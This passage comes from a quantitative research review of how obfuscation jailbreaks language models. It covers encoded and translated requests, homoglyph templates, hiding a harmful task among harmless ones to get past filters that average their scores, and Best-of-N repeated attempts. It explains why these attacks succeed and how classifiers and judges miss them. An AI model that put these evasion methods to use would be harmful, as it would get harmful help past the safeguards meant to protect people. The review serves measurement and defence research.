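UR rose by between 15.2 and 41.0 percentage points from the first version to the third, while the ASR did not change in a consistent direction. Separate thresholds for answering a request and for recognising it as harmful would allow this, because clearer wording makes both easier. Clearer wording should produce more harmful answers if the original disguise was heavier than the level at which they peak, and fewer if it was lighter. But nobody had measured where each language model started relative to its peak, so the threshold model could have fitted any result.

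The first English version keeps most of the vagueness of the Toki Pona original, yet GPT-4o's UR was 66.7% on the English and only 15.2% on the Toki Pona. Much of the difficulty apparently came from reading Toki Pona rather than from information lost in translation, although the two versions were also scored under different rules.

In newer models, too, understanding a request is separate from giving a harmful answer. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models in African languages and sorted their responses into harmful answers, refusals and deflections, which are neither. From English to the African languages, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals fell from 76.0% to 53.6% and its deflections rose from 21.9% to 44.0%. Its ASR was 2.1% in English and 2.4% in the African languages, which alone would suggest equal safety.

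Better understanding can turn deflections into harmful answers. On locally written requests in Amharic, Grok-3 deflected 50% and gave harmful answers to 13.1%. Its successor, Grok-4.3, deflected only 27% and gave harmful answers to 18.4%. In most of the other languages, the successor gave harmful answers less often, so improved safety training must usually have outweighed improved understanding.

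However, deflection is a looser measure than UR. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected more than a fifth of the English requests, which it could surely read, so some deflections are probably ways of avoiding the request. The automatic judge was also unreliable in some languages. It agreed with native speakers on 80% of responses in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic.

### Blocked outputs

An empty response can look like a failure to understand. Jiang and colleagues keep such outputs in the total but count them as neither recovered nor harmful. In formal logic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned nothing they could analyse for 42 of the 105 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 for 60. Among the remaining tasks, Sonnet recovered 61 of 63 and Opus 43 of 45, so the low URs in the first table come almost entirely from blocking. Excluding the blocked tasks also raises the ASRs, from 18.1% to 30% for Sonnet and from 6.7% to 16% for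 Opus.

The block may come from outside the language model. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, starting with the Claude 4 models, classifiers can stop a reply while the model is producing it. A classifier that stops every request in a Caesar cipher may have decoded the text and found harm, or it may react to any text that looks encoded. Jiang and colleagues sent no harmless requests in the cipher, so their results can't show which explanation is correct.

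*SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026), by contrast, counts an empty output as a refusal, on the grounds that the model has declined to engage. Jiang and colleagues counted the two Claude models as recovering none of the requests in the cipher. Under the *SpeechJBB* rule, the models would have refused all of them, but the attack success rate would still be zero.

### How scoring rules change the understanding rate

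UR is judged from a model's response, and a short refusal gives little evidence of whether the model understood the request. When a model answers a plain English request with "I can't help with that", the judge that Jiang and colleagues used counts the request as understood unless the response shows signs of confusion. The same reply to a request in Toki Pona, Zulu or Yoruba counts as recovery only if it names the task. A model that refuses in identical words can therefore have a high UR in English and a low one in Zulu.

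The judge found that 51.4% of GPT-4o's Zulu responses identified the task. The figure rose to 96.2% when the team translated the same responses into English and applied the English rules. The change of rules may explain much of the increase, but translation can also alter a response, and for Qwen3-Max the figure fell from 81.9% to 60.0%.

Two members of the team independently read the Toki Pona responses. They put GPT-4o's UR at 21.0% and 13.3%, close to the judge's 15.2%. Only 7.6% of responses met the standard for both readers, while 26.7% met it for at least one. GPT-4o gave three harmful answers, so its rate of harmful help in recovered cases could therefore range from 11% to 38%. Even its highest UR estimate is far below the 96.2% for the Caesar cipher, though no second reader checked the cipher responses.

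The readers disagreed with the judge more about Gemini 3 Flash. They put its UR in Toki Pona at 41.9% and 44.8%, while the judge put it at 72.4%. Its ASR was between 25.7% and 41.0% by their labels and 56.2% by the judge's. The broad contrast between disguises is more reliable than any single percentage.

A model can also read a request and still have a low UR. In a separate test with clearer Toki Pona, the judge found that GPT-4o identified 78.1% of the tasks, but that 85.7% of its responses treated something else, such as translation, as the job. Its ASR was 3.8%. If GPT-4o stopped treating such requests as language exercises, it could give more harmful answers without getting any better at reading them.

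### Harmless requests in the same disguise

Zhang and colleagues approached the problem by studying refusal. They wrote 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, matched by theme, in homoglyphs and sent them to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Plain text: harmful / harmless refused | Harm gap | Homoglyphs: harmful / harmless refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% / 10% | +0.82 | 99% / 99% | 0.00 |
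| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% / 11% | +0.81 | 91% / 30% | +0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% / 16% | +0.79 | 93% / 48% | +0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% / 1% | +0.37 | 91% / 63% | +0.28 |

When requests were disguised, Llama's refusals no longer depended on whether the request was harmful, while Qwen's mostly still did. The results for harmful requests alone hide this difference, because the four models look almost equally safe and Llama looks safest. In a threshold model, a 99% refusal rate would normally mean that the disguise was well below the recognition threshold, but for Llama it is no evidence of recognition, since Llama refused harmless requests just as often.

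A test with only harmful requests can also miss real progress. Between the first and last of Tülu's three released post-training versions, refusals of harmful requests written in homoglyphs fell from 99% to 94%, which looks like a slight loss of safety. But refusals of harmless ones fell from 79% to 48%, so the harm gap, the difference between the two rates, grew from 0.20 to 0.46. The gap in plain text grew by about as much, from 0.55 to 0.80, so the difference between the plain and disguised gaps hardly changed.

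A model can have a harm gap of zero because it refuses everything, answers everything, or understands nothing and replies at random. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked the models to decode the text and restate it. All four decoded between 88% and 98% of the harmful requests written in homoglyphs.

At first they measured decoding only on harmful requests, so the models might have refused harmless ones because they decoded them less well. They then measured it on both sets, for four models and four encodings. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the two decoding rates differed by at most two percentage points. The exception was Tülu with homoglyphs, which decoded 78% of the harmless requests and 88% of the harmful ones. That difference could account for only a small part of its harm gap.

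This check shows that Llama could decode the text, but not that it did so before refusing. The check told Llama to decode the text, whereas a model given only the disguised request may refuse because the text looks strange, before decoding it.

The study may also count some failures to understand as refusals, because its judge was told to count a response as a refusal if it only repeated the disguised text or was irrelevant to the request. When two other AI models labelled a sample, they classed an estimated 63% and 49% of these refusals as repetition or irrelevance. Leaving out the responses that repeated the text changed Llama's harm gap under homoglyphs by only 0.002, but that analysis still included the irrelevant responses.

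Zhang and colleagues do not report how often models gave harmful help (the attack success rate), because their automatic jailbreak judge marked 61% to 70% of responses to plain harmless requests as successful attacks. Ceccatelli and colleagues measured both harmful answers and compliance with harmless requests in nine models that accept speech. When spoken requests mixed two languages other than English instead of using a single language, compliance with harmless requests fell from 70.9% to 55.7%, but harmful answers rose from 16.4% to 20.9%.

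Worse understanding alone should have made harmful answers less common, but they became more common, so refusal must have weakened by more than understanding did. The rise in harmful answers despite worse understanding is better evidence for a vulnerable interval than the rise alone. The rise is an average across models, though, and SALMoNN's rate of harmful answers fell from 24.8% to 10.7%.

### Separating the template from the disguise

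Zhang and colleagues had put the homoglyph requests inside a template, a short introduction that described the text as encoded. To find out how much of the effect came from this introduction, they added a third condition with the same template around undisguised text. They reran all three conditions, so the figures differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Harm gap, plain text | Harm gap, template only | Harm gap, template and homoglyphs |
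|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.83 | +0.16 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.82 | +0.80 | +0.55 |
| Tülu-3-8B | +0.80 | +0.52 | +0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.36 | +0.48 | +0.27 |

Llama refused 10% of the harmless requests in plain text and 83% when the same unaltered text was placed inside the template. The template therefore caused about four fifths of Llama's loss. For Qwen, the template made almost no difference, and the changed characters caused nearly all of the loss.

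This is a problem for any threshold model that uses only the obfuscation degree of the request. In the template-only condition, that degree is zero when measured in characters, so the threshold model predicts no change from plain text. Researchers who compared only plain text with the full disguise would attribute Llama's behaviour to the homoglyphs and misplace its recognition threshold. The template-only condition is a little artificial, since it falsely announces an encoding, which may itself seem suspicious. It still shows that researchers need to keep the wording around a request the same while they vary the disguise.

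### A second encoding and the readiness to refuse

Only two of the seven encodings that Zhang and colleagues screened were readable and free enough of repeated text on more than one model. The second, the mathematical bold alphabet, produced a different pattern.

| Model | Homoglyphs: harmful / harmless refused | Harm gap | Bold alphabet: harmful / harmless refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
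| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% / 99% | 0.00 | 59% / 41% | +0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% / 33% | +0.59 | 86% / 9% | +0.77 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 93% / 51% | +0.42 | 44% / 6% | +0.38 |

The table leaves out Mistral, which could not read the bold alphabet. Llama's gap disappeared completely only under homoglyphs. Tülu refused 93% of the harmful requests under one encoding and 44% under the other, though its gap was nearly the same under both. The harm gap therefore does not capture a difference in refusal rates that matters for preventing harmful answers.

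Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people notice a signal from how readily they report one, can describe this difference. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests refused and *F* the share of harmless ones refused. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right],$$

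where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d*′ means that refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower *c* means that the model refuses more readily, whatever the request.

Applied to the refusal rates that Zhang and colleagues report for Tülu, these formulas give the following values:

| Condition | Separation, *d*′ | Criterion, *c* |
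|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2.6 | −0.3 |
| Homoglyphs | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| Bold alphabet | 1.4 | +0.9 |

The bold alphabet and homoglyphs each reduced Tülu's ability to separate harmful from harmless requests by nearly half, but they moved its readiness to refuse in opposite directions. If the recognition threshold were defined as the point where half of harmful requests get through, the bold alphabet would be above it and homoglyphs far below it, even though Tülu distinguished harm about equally well under both.

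Gupta and Tanwisuth tested undisguised requests on 13 models while changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The prompts changed *c* much more than *d*′. Every model refused more readily when told to prioritise refusal than when told to answer directly, but its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones did not reliably improve. A threshold model with only *a* and *b* has no term for readiness to refuse, so the effect of a new system prompt could be mistaken for a change in how well a safeguard understands disguised text.

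These results cover two encodings and a few small models, and larger models may behave differently. With 100 requests of each kind, a difference in harm gap of less than about 0.15 could easily be chance. Every model refused close to 100% of the harmful requests written in homoglyphs, so a ceiling effect may have hidden differences between the models. Zhang and colleagues tested each encoding at only one strength, so their study cannot locate a threshold, but it shows what a study looking for one would need to control.

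### Measurements for a fair test

A fair test has to begin with the judge, because its errors can imitate the rise and fall that threshold models predict. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how a judge's errors affect the measured rate. If α is the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge counts and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then

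$$\text{expected ASR} = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose the true attack success rate (ASR) is 5% at every obfuscation degree and the judge counts 90% of real successes. If it also wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes on plain text and 20% on moderately disguised text, where responses are more garbled, the measured ASR rises from about 5% to 24%. If heavier disguises then lead models to say plainly that they can't read the text, the false-positive rate *f* falls again, and the measured ASR peaks at moderate obfuscation even though the models are no more vulnerable there.

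Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and jailbreak method. A test of a threshold model also needs the judge's accuracy at each degree of obfuscation, measured against human labels. Judges can disagree in either direction, so using a stricter judge is not enough. Nguyen and colleagues found that, in 150 cases of a jailbreak based on layered fiction, a trained classifier counted no successes while a language model with a written scoring guide counted 56. For translated requests, the classifier counted more successes than the language model.

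With a reliable judge, researchers could vary the strength of one disguise and test both kinds of request at each level. The figures below are invented to show how researchers could find the thresholds from such results.

| Obfuscation degree | Harmless tasks recovered | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harm gap | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 97% | 2% | 0.95 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 88% | 4% | 0.84 | 10% |
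| 0.4 | 90% | 47% | 5% | 0.42 | 42% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 31% | 28% | 0.03 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 62% | 61% | 0.01 | 0% |

The model recovers half of the harmless tasks at a degree of 0.6, which gives an estimate of *b*. A reasonable estimate of *a* is just before 0.4, where the harm gap falls to half of its starting value. The model still recovers about 90% of tasks at that point, so lost understanding can't explain most of the fall. Refusals of harmful requests rise again at 0.8, but refusals of harmless ones rise equally, so the safeguard has not started to recognise harm again. A study that tested only plain text and a degree of 0.8 would report ASRs of 2% and 0% and miss the interval.

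For the estimates to be meaningful, the template, system prompt and number of attempts should also stay the same at every degree of obfuscation. Researchers should also test plain requests outside the template. For each harmful request, as well as on average, they should record whether the model attempted the task, refused, gave harmful help or returned nothing. They should record blocked outputs separately, and testing harmless requests in the same disguise would show whether the block depends on content.

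The estimate of *b* is a prediction only if researchers set it before they look at the results for harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues chose their encodings and cut-offs using the same 200 requests they report results on, and they recommend a new set for the next study. That set would also have to be larger, because with 100 requests of each kind, the margin of error on a harm gap can reach ±0.14. Reducing it to ±0.05 would take about 770 requests of each kind at every degree.

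## Harmful intent diluted among harmless tasks

A sender can also obfuscate a harmful request while leaving every word readable, by putting it in the same query as several harmless tasks that can hide its purpose. *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (Tian and Tandon, 2026) treats this as a problem about averages.

### Prior and posterior

Their mathematical model starts with a fixed collection of *n* tasks. Each task has a harm probability ε, which is the probability that a chosen judge, such as a person or a safety classifier, would call it harmful. The prior ρ is the average over the whole collection, and the posterior *r* is the average over the *k* tasks in one query:

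$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i, \qquad r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{query}}\epsilon_i.$$

The prior is the estimated probability that a request is harmful before anyone has seen the query. Tian and Tandon call the intent perfectly hidden when *r* = ρ, because learning which tasks the query contains then doesn't change the estimate.

Suppose a query contains one task with a harm probability of 0.90 and three harmless tasks with a harm probability of 0.02 each. The posterior is (0.90 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.02)/4 = 0.24, so the intent is perfectly hidden if the prior is also 0.24. If the prior is 0.10, hiding it perfectly requires ten harmless tasks instead of three, since (0.90 + 10 × 0.02)/11 = 0.10.

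Tian and Tandon's experiments used a collection of 100 harmful tasks and 50 harmless ones, which gives a prior of about 0.65. A query that matched this prior would still seem more likely to be harmful than not. They therefore used a benchmark of 0.103 instead, based on an assumed mix of 10% harmful and 90% harmless tasks. They chose this mix for convenience and did not estimate it from real traffic.

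### When the average is the wrong estimate

The posterior equals the average only if each task in the query is equally likely to be the user's real aim, as it would be if the user had one aim and added other tasks at random from the collection. But someone hiding a harmful request would add harmless tasks, as Tian and Tandon did in their experiments, so a query with one suspicious task and several harmless ones is itself evidence of the aim. If a reader gives the suspicious task a 70% chance of being the real aim and the other three 10% each, the estimate rises from 0.24 to 0.64. Tian and Tandon acknowledge that a sender may choose tasks differently, but they still define the posterior under random choice.

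More fundamentally, a safeguard only has to detect whether any of the tasks is harmful, because a language model that carries out all four gives harmful help whichever one the user cared about. If the four judgements are independent, the probability that at least one task is harmful is 1 − 0.10 × 0.98³, or about 0.91. A reader who judges the query by its worst part takes the maximum, 0.90. Adding harmless tasks lowers neither figure.

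Real safety classifiers have the same weakness when they average. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on very long prompts, some of which contained a plainly worded harmful request among harmless code.

| How the probe combined its scores | Harmful requests missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
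|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Highest single scores | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Highest average within a short window | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The averaging probe missed only 13.69% of harmful requests in short prompts, so the surrounding code caused most of its failures. The probes also differed in other ways, so the table does not exactly isolate the effect of averaging. It does show that relying on the maximum can cause false alarms, since one misleading word can trigger one and a longer prompt has more words that might.

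*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* proposes a compromise in which the probe averages only the eight highest-scoring short passages, so a single alarming biological term in a harmless discussion counts for less. With the false-alarm rate held at 1%, the full method raised the detection rate by about 36% relative to strong existing probes. In the four-task example, averaging the two highest scores gives 0.46, and adding more harmless tasks that score 0.02 does not lower it.

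Another option is to judge the answer, which shows what help the model is giving. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) distinguishes harmful prompts from harmful responses, and tries to predict whether a response will be harmful from its first few tokens. Those tokens might reveal less when a response covers several tasks, since they may concern only a harmless one. *Magnet* (2026) describes a defence that checks whether a user has accumulated the components of something harmful across sessions, whatever purpose the user gave.

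### Exact matching and filter thresholds

Tian and Tandon prove that deciding whether a limited number of tasks can match the prior exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem resembles choosing a few weights from a pile so that they add up to an exact total, which in the worst case may require trying a huge number of combinations.

A filter with a threshold is easier to satisfy than an exact match because it accepts any query whose average is at or below a limit. The average does not have to equal the limit, so a short calculation can find the smallest query that passes. Filters that accept or reject queries work with a threshold, so the difficulty of exact matching gives defenders little protection.

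If the limit is 0.25, the example passes with three harmless tasks (average 0.24) but not with two (average 0.31). The filter's recognition threshold *a*, measured in tasks per query and counting the harmful one, is therefore between three and four. A filter that takes the maximum instead of the average would reject the query however many harmless tasks it contained, so it has no recognition threshold on this scale.

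### Experiments with mixed queries

Tian and Tandon tested 100 harmful requests on seven open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, assigned an average harm probability of 0.974 to the harmful requests and 0.006 to the harmless tasks. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, wrote queries that combined each request with one to five harmless tasks. They tried each request once on its own and 20 times with each number of harmless tasks. A classifier judged whether each response gave harmful help, and a request counted as a success at a given number of harmless tasks if any attempt with that many or fewer had worked.

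Qwen3-4B gave harmful help with 3% of the requests when they were sent alone. This rose to 86% once the tests included queries with one added task, and to 96% once they included queries with up to five. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which is the same size but had different post-training, the figures were 0%, 35% and 73%. Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters reached 99% and 97% with up to five added tasks, so post-training seemed to matter more than size.

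These figures exaggerate the effect of dilution. The direct request was tried once, while the 86% figure is based on 21 attempts per request and the 96% figure on 101. Qwen3-32B also reworded every request as it combined the tasks, and Tian and Tandon did not test 20 reworded versions with no added task for comparison. The judge's errors also accumulate over attempts. If the judge had a 1% chance of wrongly passing each failed response, independently of the others, about 64% of requests would count as successes after 101 attempts even if none had actually succeeded.

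An increase doesn't always mean that a safeguard failed. Gemma-3-4B-PT rose from 19% to 96%, but it is a base model with only pre-training, so its low starting rate probably reflects an inability to follow instructions rather than refusal. It returned 4,718 blank responses, which counted as failures.

The results only weakly support the idea that a low average hides the intent. Most of the increase for Qwen3-4B had already happened with one added task, when the average was still about 0.49. Four more tasks lowered the average to about 0.17 but added only ten percentage points to the increase. A safeguard that refused requests above some average between 0.49 and 0.97 would produce this pattern, but so might rewording and repeated attempts. The median request would need about 9.7 tasks to match the benchmark of 0.103, counting a fraction of a task as a partial weight. The tests stopped at six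 tasks, so they hardly tested exact matching.

The wording of the queries affected the results. When the smaller Qwen3-14B wrote queries from the same sets of tasks, the final success rate against Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was 57% instead of 73%. The posterior cannot explain this difference because it averages the scores of the separate tasks, so it is the same for both sets of queries. Tian and Tandon also define a posterior for the finished query, but they submitted every query without screening, so the experiments do not show how many a filter would have accepted.

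### How added tasks weaken the original request

In theory, making a disguised request clearer also makes it easier to recognise as harmful. Tian and Tandon measure clarity by how much a query raises the probability a reader gives to the original request being the real aim. Let that probability be *p* in the four-task example. If the wording gives no other evidence of harm, the reader's harm estimate is 0.90*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*). It stays at 0.24 only if *p* is 0.25, and rises to 0.46 if *p* is 0.5.

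Tian and Tandon had a second judge score how fully each response carried out the harmful request. A score of 0 means a refusal, a deflection or an answer to only the harmless tasks, and 1 means complete fulfilment. The table shows the average score over all responses at each size.

| Model | Request alone | Two tasks | Four tasks | Six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.233 | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.061 |
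| Qwen3-8B | 0.128 | 0.090 | 0.079 | 0.068 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.108 | 0.087 | 0.067 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 0.098 | 0.063 | 0.065 | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 0.135 | 0.114 | 0.105 | 0.112 |

Fulfilment tended to fall as tasks were added, although the last two models show no steady decline after the first added task. The cumulative success rate rose over the same range, but it could not have fallen, because a request that succeeded once continued to count as a success. A high cumulative rate is compatible with low fulfilment. Mistral-7B, for example, gave harmful help at least once for 99% of the requests, even though its average response to a six-task query scored 0.061.

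The scores do not show why fulfilment fell. A refusal and an answer that omits the harmful task both receive 0, so a lower average could mean that the model recognised the harm more often or that it overlooked the request more often. The baselines are also doubtful. According to the first judge, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 gave no harmful help with any direct request, yet it scored 0.098 on them. Its later fall to 0.063 therefore can't reflect a loss of harmful help. Mistral-7B is better evidence because it complied with 60% of the direct requests, but a larger share of failures would lower its average even if its successful answers stayed as complete.

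### Comparison with corrupted characters

Mistral-7B lost more than half of its fulfilment score with the first added task and much less with each of the next four. This loss does not look like the logistic recovery curve for corrupted characters, which starts with a plateau. If *b* were the number of tasks at which half of the original score remains, it would be about two for Mistral-7B and above six for Qwen3-8B, which still had 53% of its score at six tasks. Harmful answers fell to zero at the hardest settings in the letter-code tests by Huang and colleagues, but the mixed-query results show no comparable cut-off.

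Adding text also harms comprehension less than removing or altering words. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) gave five models harmless questions and damaged the text in four ways, at rates from 10% to 100%. Accuracy fell steadily as the rate rose. Deleting or replacing words did the most harm, shuffling the letters inside words did less, and inserting irrelevant sentences did the least. This makes sense because the inserted sentences leave the original question intact. Unlike an irrelevant sentence, however, each extra task also requires output, so the original request can be left out of the answer even when the model has read it correctly.

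Tests with harmless instructions suggest how large this second effect might be. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models to write short texts that followed up to 12 checkable rules, such as avoiding a certain letter. The average chance of following any one rule was well described by

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1},$$

where *k* is the number of rules. This gives 72% for one rule and 48% for six, a loss of one third. The chance of following every rule fell much faster. With eight rules, the models followed about 41% of individual rules but all eight in only 5.7% of cases. The slower decline is the relevant one for a disguised request, because a sender who wants only the harmful task done does not mind if the others fail.

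Many of the failures were near misses, which suggests that the models understood the rule but did not follow it throughout. A model that failed similarly on a mixed query might still have recovered the task from the query without carrying it out correctly. Rules for a single text are not separate tasks, so the one-third loss is only a rough guide to mixed queries.

The shape of the decline also varies between models. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, describes an earlier experiment in which 20 models had to include 10 to 500 specified words in a report. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed almost flawless up to a point and then failed quickly, while GPT-4.1 declined linearly and GPT-4o exponentially. A recovery threshold would fit only the first of these patterns well. In Kutomanov's own experiment, GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 word-replacement rules with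 95% of replacements correct. Such rules are far simpler than the tasks in a mixed query, but the result suggests that six tasks need not be close to a model's limit.

The basic model in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out this loss. An attacker hides a purpose by combining *k* styles, such as metaphor, and a defender has a limited budget for screening prompts and answers. With 20 styles there are 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, so the budget covers a smaller share of the combinations as *k* grows. Wu and colleagues conclude that the defence fails completely as the number of combinations grows. This result assumes that learning to detect one combination does not help detect another, and that every answer the defender fails to reject is equally useful to the attacker. The basic model therefore has no equivalent of the recovery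 threshold, but Wu and colleagues accept that usefulness can fall as more styles are combined and include this in a more realistic version.

### Success and stealth in vision-language models

Kao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Great Contradiction Showdown*, had already proposed such a trade-off for models that take images as well as text. Let *X* be the harmful response an attacker wants, out of *M* possible ones, and let *I* be the number of bits the text and image together reveal about it. The initial uncertainty is *H*(*X*) bits, of which *H*(*X*) − *I* remain, so by Fano's inequality the probability of failure is at least (*H*(*X*) − *I* − 1)/log₂ *M*.

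Kao and colleagues illustrate this with a list of 1,730 banned words and phrases, for which log₂ *M* is about 10.8. If *H*(*X*) is 10 bits and the prompt reveals 2 of them, the attempt must fail at least 65% of the time. If it reveals 8, the minimum drops to 9%. They plot such curves from the formula, not from tests on models. The bound also does not account for refusal. A prompt could reveal everything about the wanted response and still fail because the model recognises it as harmful.

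They connect success with stealth through the entropy gap, the difference between two regions of an image in how varied their pixel values are. A doctored image often has a large gap, which makes it easier to detect. They claim that closing the gap also minimises *I*, so a stealthier image must be less effective. But the proof only places an upper limit on *I*, and lowering that limit need not lower *I* itself.

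A smaller entropy gap between two regions does not reliably lower the limit. If the regions have entropies of 7 bits and 1 bit, the gap is 6 bits and the relevant term in the limit is 10 bits. If both have entropies of 7 bits, there is no gap, but the term is 14 bits. Pixel entropy also measures visual variety rather than meaning, so it is a poor guide to how much an image reveals about a request.

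The experiments fit a trade-off better than the proof does. The detector separated images made by an existing method, HADES, from natural ones with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99. For a stealthier method that Kao and colleagues designed, the AUROC was 0.45 to 0.62, close to guessing. On Gemini, HADES had an average success rate of 25% and the stealthier method 17%. But the stealthier method did slightly better on requests about self-harm, and both methods succeeded only about 1% of the time on GPT-4o. The methods also differ in much more than stealth, so stealth may not have caused the lower success rate.

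Later evidence supports the idea that clearer harmful content can help an attack. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026), the attack success rate rose with the amount of harmful information in the images. The scrambled-image tests by Zhou and colleagues suggest that clearer content helps only when the safeguard doesn't react to it.

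## How success grows with repeated attempts

The mixed-query experiments allowed up to 101 attempts per request, so their success rates are a poor guide to how often a single attempt succeeds. Researchers can also use repeated attempts to test mathematical models of obfuscation. A model that gives the chance of success for one random variation of a request also implies how the success rate grows with the number of variations, and researchers can compare that curve with measurements.

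### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happens on the other attempts. All *n* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

The ASR for a set of requests is the average of this quantity, and requests differ in *p*. The table shows three requests whose average *p* is 0.07 and compares them with a set in which every *p* is 0.07.

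| Attempts | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.001 | Average of the three | Every *p* = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The average of the three rises slowly because the easy request succeeds early and later attempts help only with the resistant ones. For a given average *p*, any variation in *p* between requests lowers the ASR when there is more than one attempt.

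For recent language models with very low success rates, the effect of repeated attempts depends heavily on how much the chance of success varies between requests. In Franco's test of fixed disguises, Claude Fable 5 gave 17 harmful answers in 46,956 attempts. If every request had that same chance on every attempt, about 97% of requests would succeed within 10,000 attempts. If only 17 of the 7,826 requests could ever succeed, the ASR would stay at 0.2% regardless of the number of attempts.

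### The power law

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how success grows over thousands of attempts. They randomly changed the capitalization, letter order and individual characters in 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. They tried up to 10,000 variations of each request, and people reviewed the responses that an automatic judge had flagged. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack success rate was 0.6% with one unaltered attempt, 41% with 100 variations and 78% with 10,000.

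For most of the language models they tested, the growth was close to a power law:

$$-\ln(\mathrm{ASR}) = c\,n^{-s}$$

The constants *c* and *s* replace the paper's *a* and *b*, which would be easy to confuse with the two thresholds. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −ln(ASR) is 0.89 at 100 variations and 0.25 at 10,000. A power law through those two points has an *s* of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in variations divides −ln(ASR) by about 1.9. It gives an ASR of 62% at 1,000 variations.

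Taking logarithms again gives ln(−ln(ASR)) = ln *c* − *s* ln *n*, so a plot of ln(−ln(ASR)) against ln *n* should be a straight line. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the interval model, print this equation with the minus sign outside both logarithms, which appears to be a misprint because it would require the logarithm of a negative number.

Hughes and colleagues also fitted the power law to the first 1,000 text variations and used it to predict the ASR at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final rates. GPT-4o's curve bent slightly away from the power-law line, towards faster success, and attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded much faster than any power law would allow.

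### Why averaging produces a power law

For a single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a success probability *p* of 0.01, every further 100 attempts multiply that chance by 0.37. A power law falls much more slowly, so it cannot describe single requests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed data from Hughes and colleagues and found exponential curves for the separate requests and a power law only in their average.

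For example, if *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests, the average chance that all *n* attempts fail is 1/(*n* + 1). That is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 100. If every request had the average *p* of 0.5, 0.1% would still have failed after ten attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, for large *n* and under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent *s* only if the share of requests with *p* below a small value *x* is proportional to *x* to the power *s*. If *s* is 0.28, the share with *p* below 0.0001 is about half the share with *p* below 0.001, so there must be a long series of increasingly resistant requests.

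Every request to Llama 3 8B succeeded within the 10,000 attempts, so none had a *p* close to zero, and the average fell faster than a power law.

This explains the power law but not why *p* varies across requests as it does. Any theory of single attempts that predicts roughly the right number of very resistant requests will also predict roughly the right curve, so matching the curve is only weak evidence for a theory.

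### The interval model's curve

Wang and colleagues tried to derive the power law from their interval model, in which a request succeeds only at obfuscation degrees between *a* and *b*. They generated 7,200 variations of each request by the random method of Hughes and colleagues and measured the obfuscation degree of each one. The degrees for a given request roughly followed a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that one variation succeeds is the part of that distribution inside the interval:

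$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b-\mu}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

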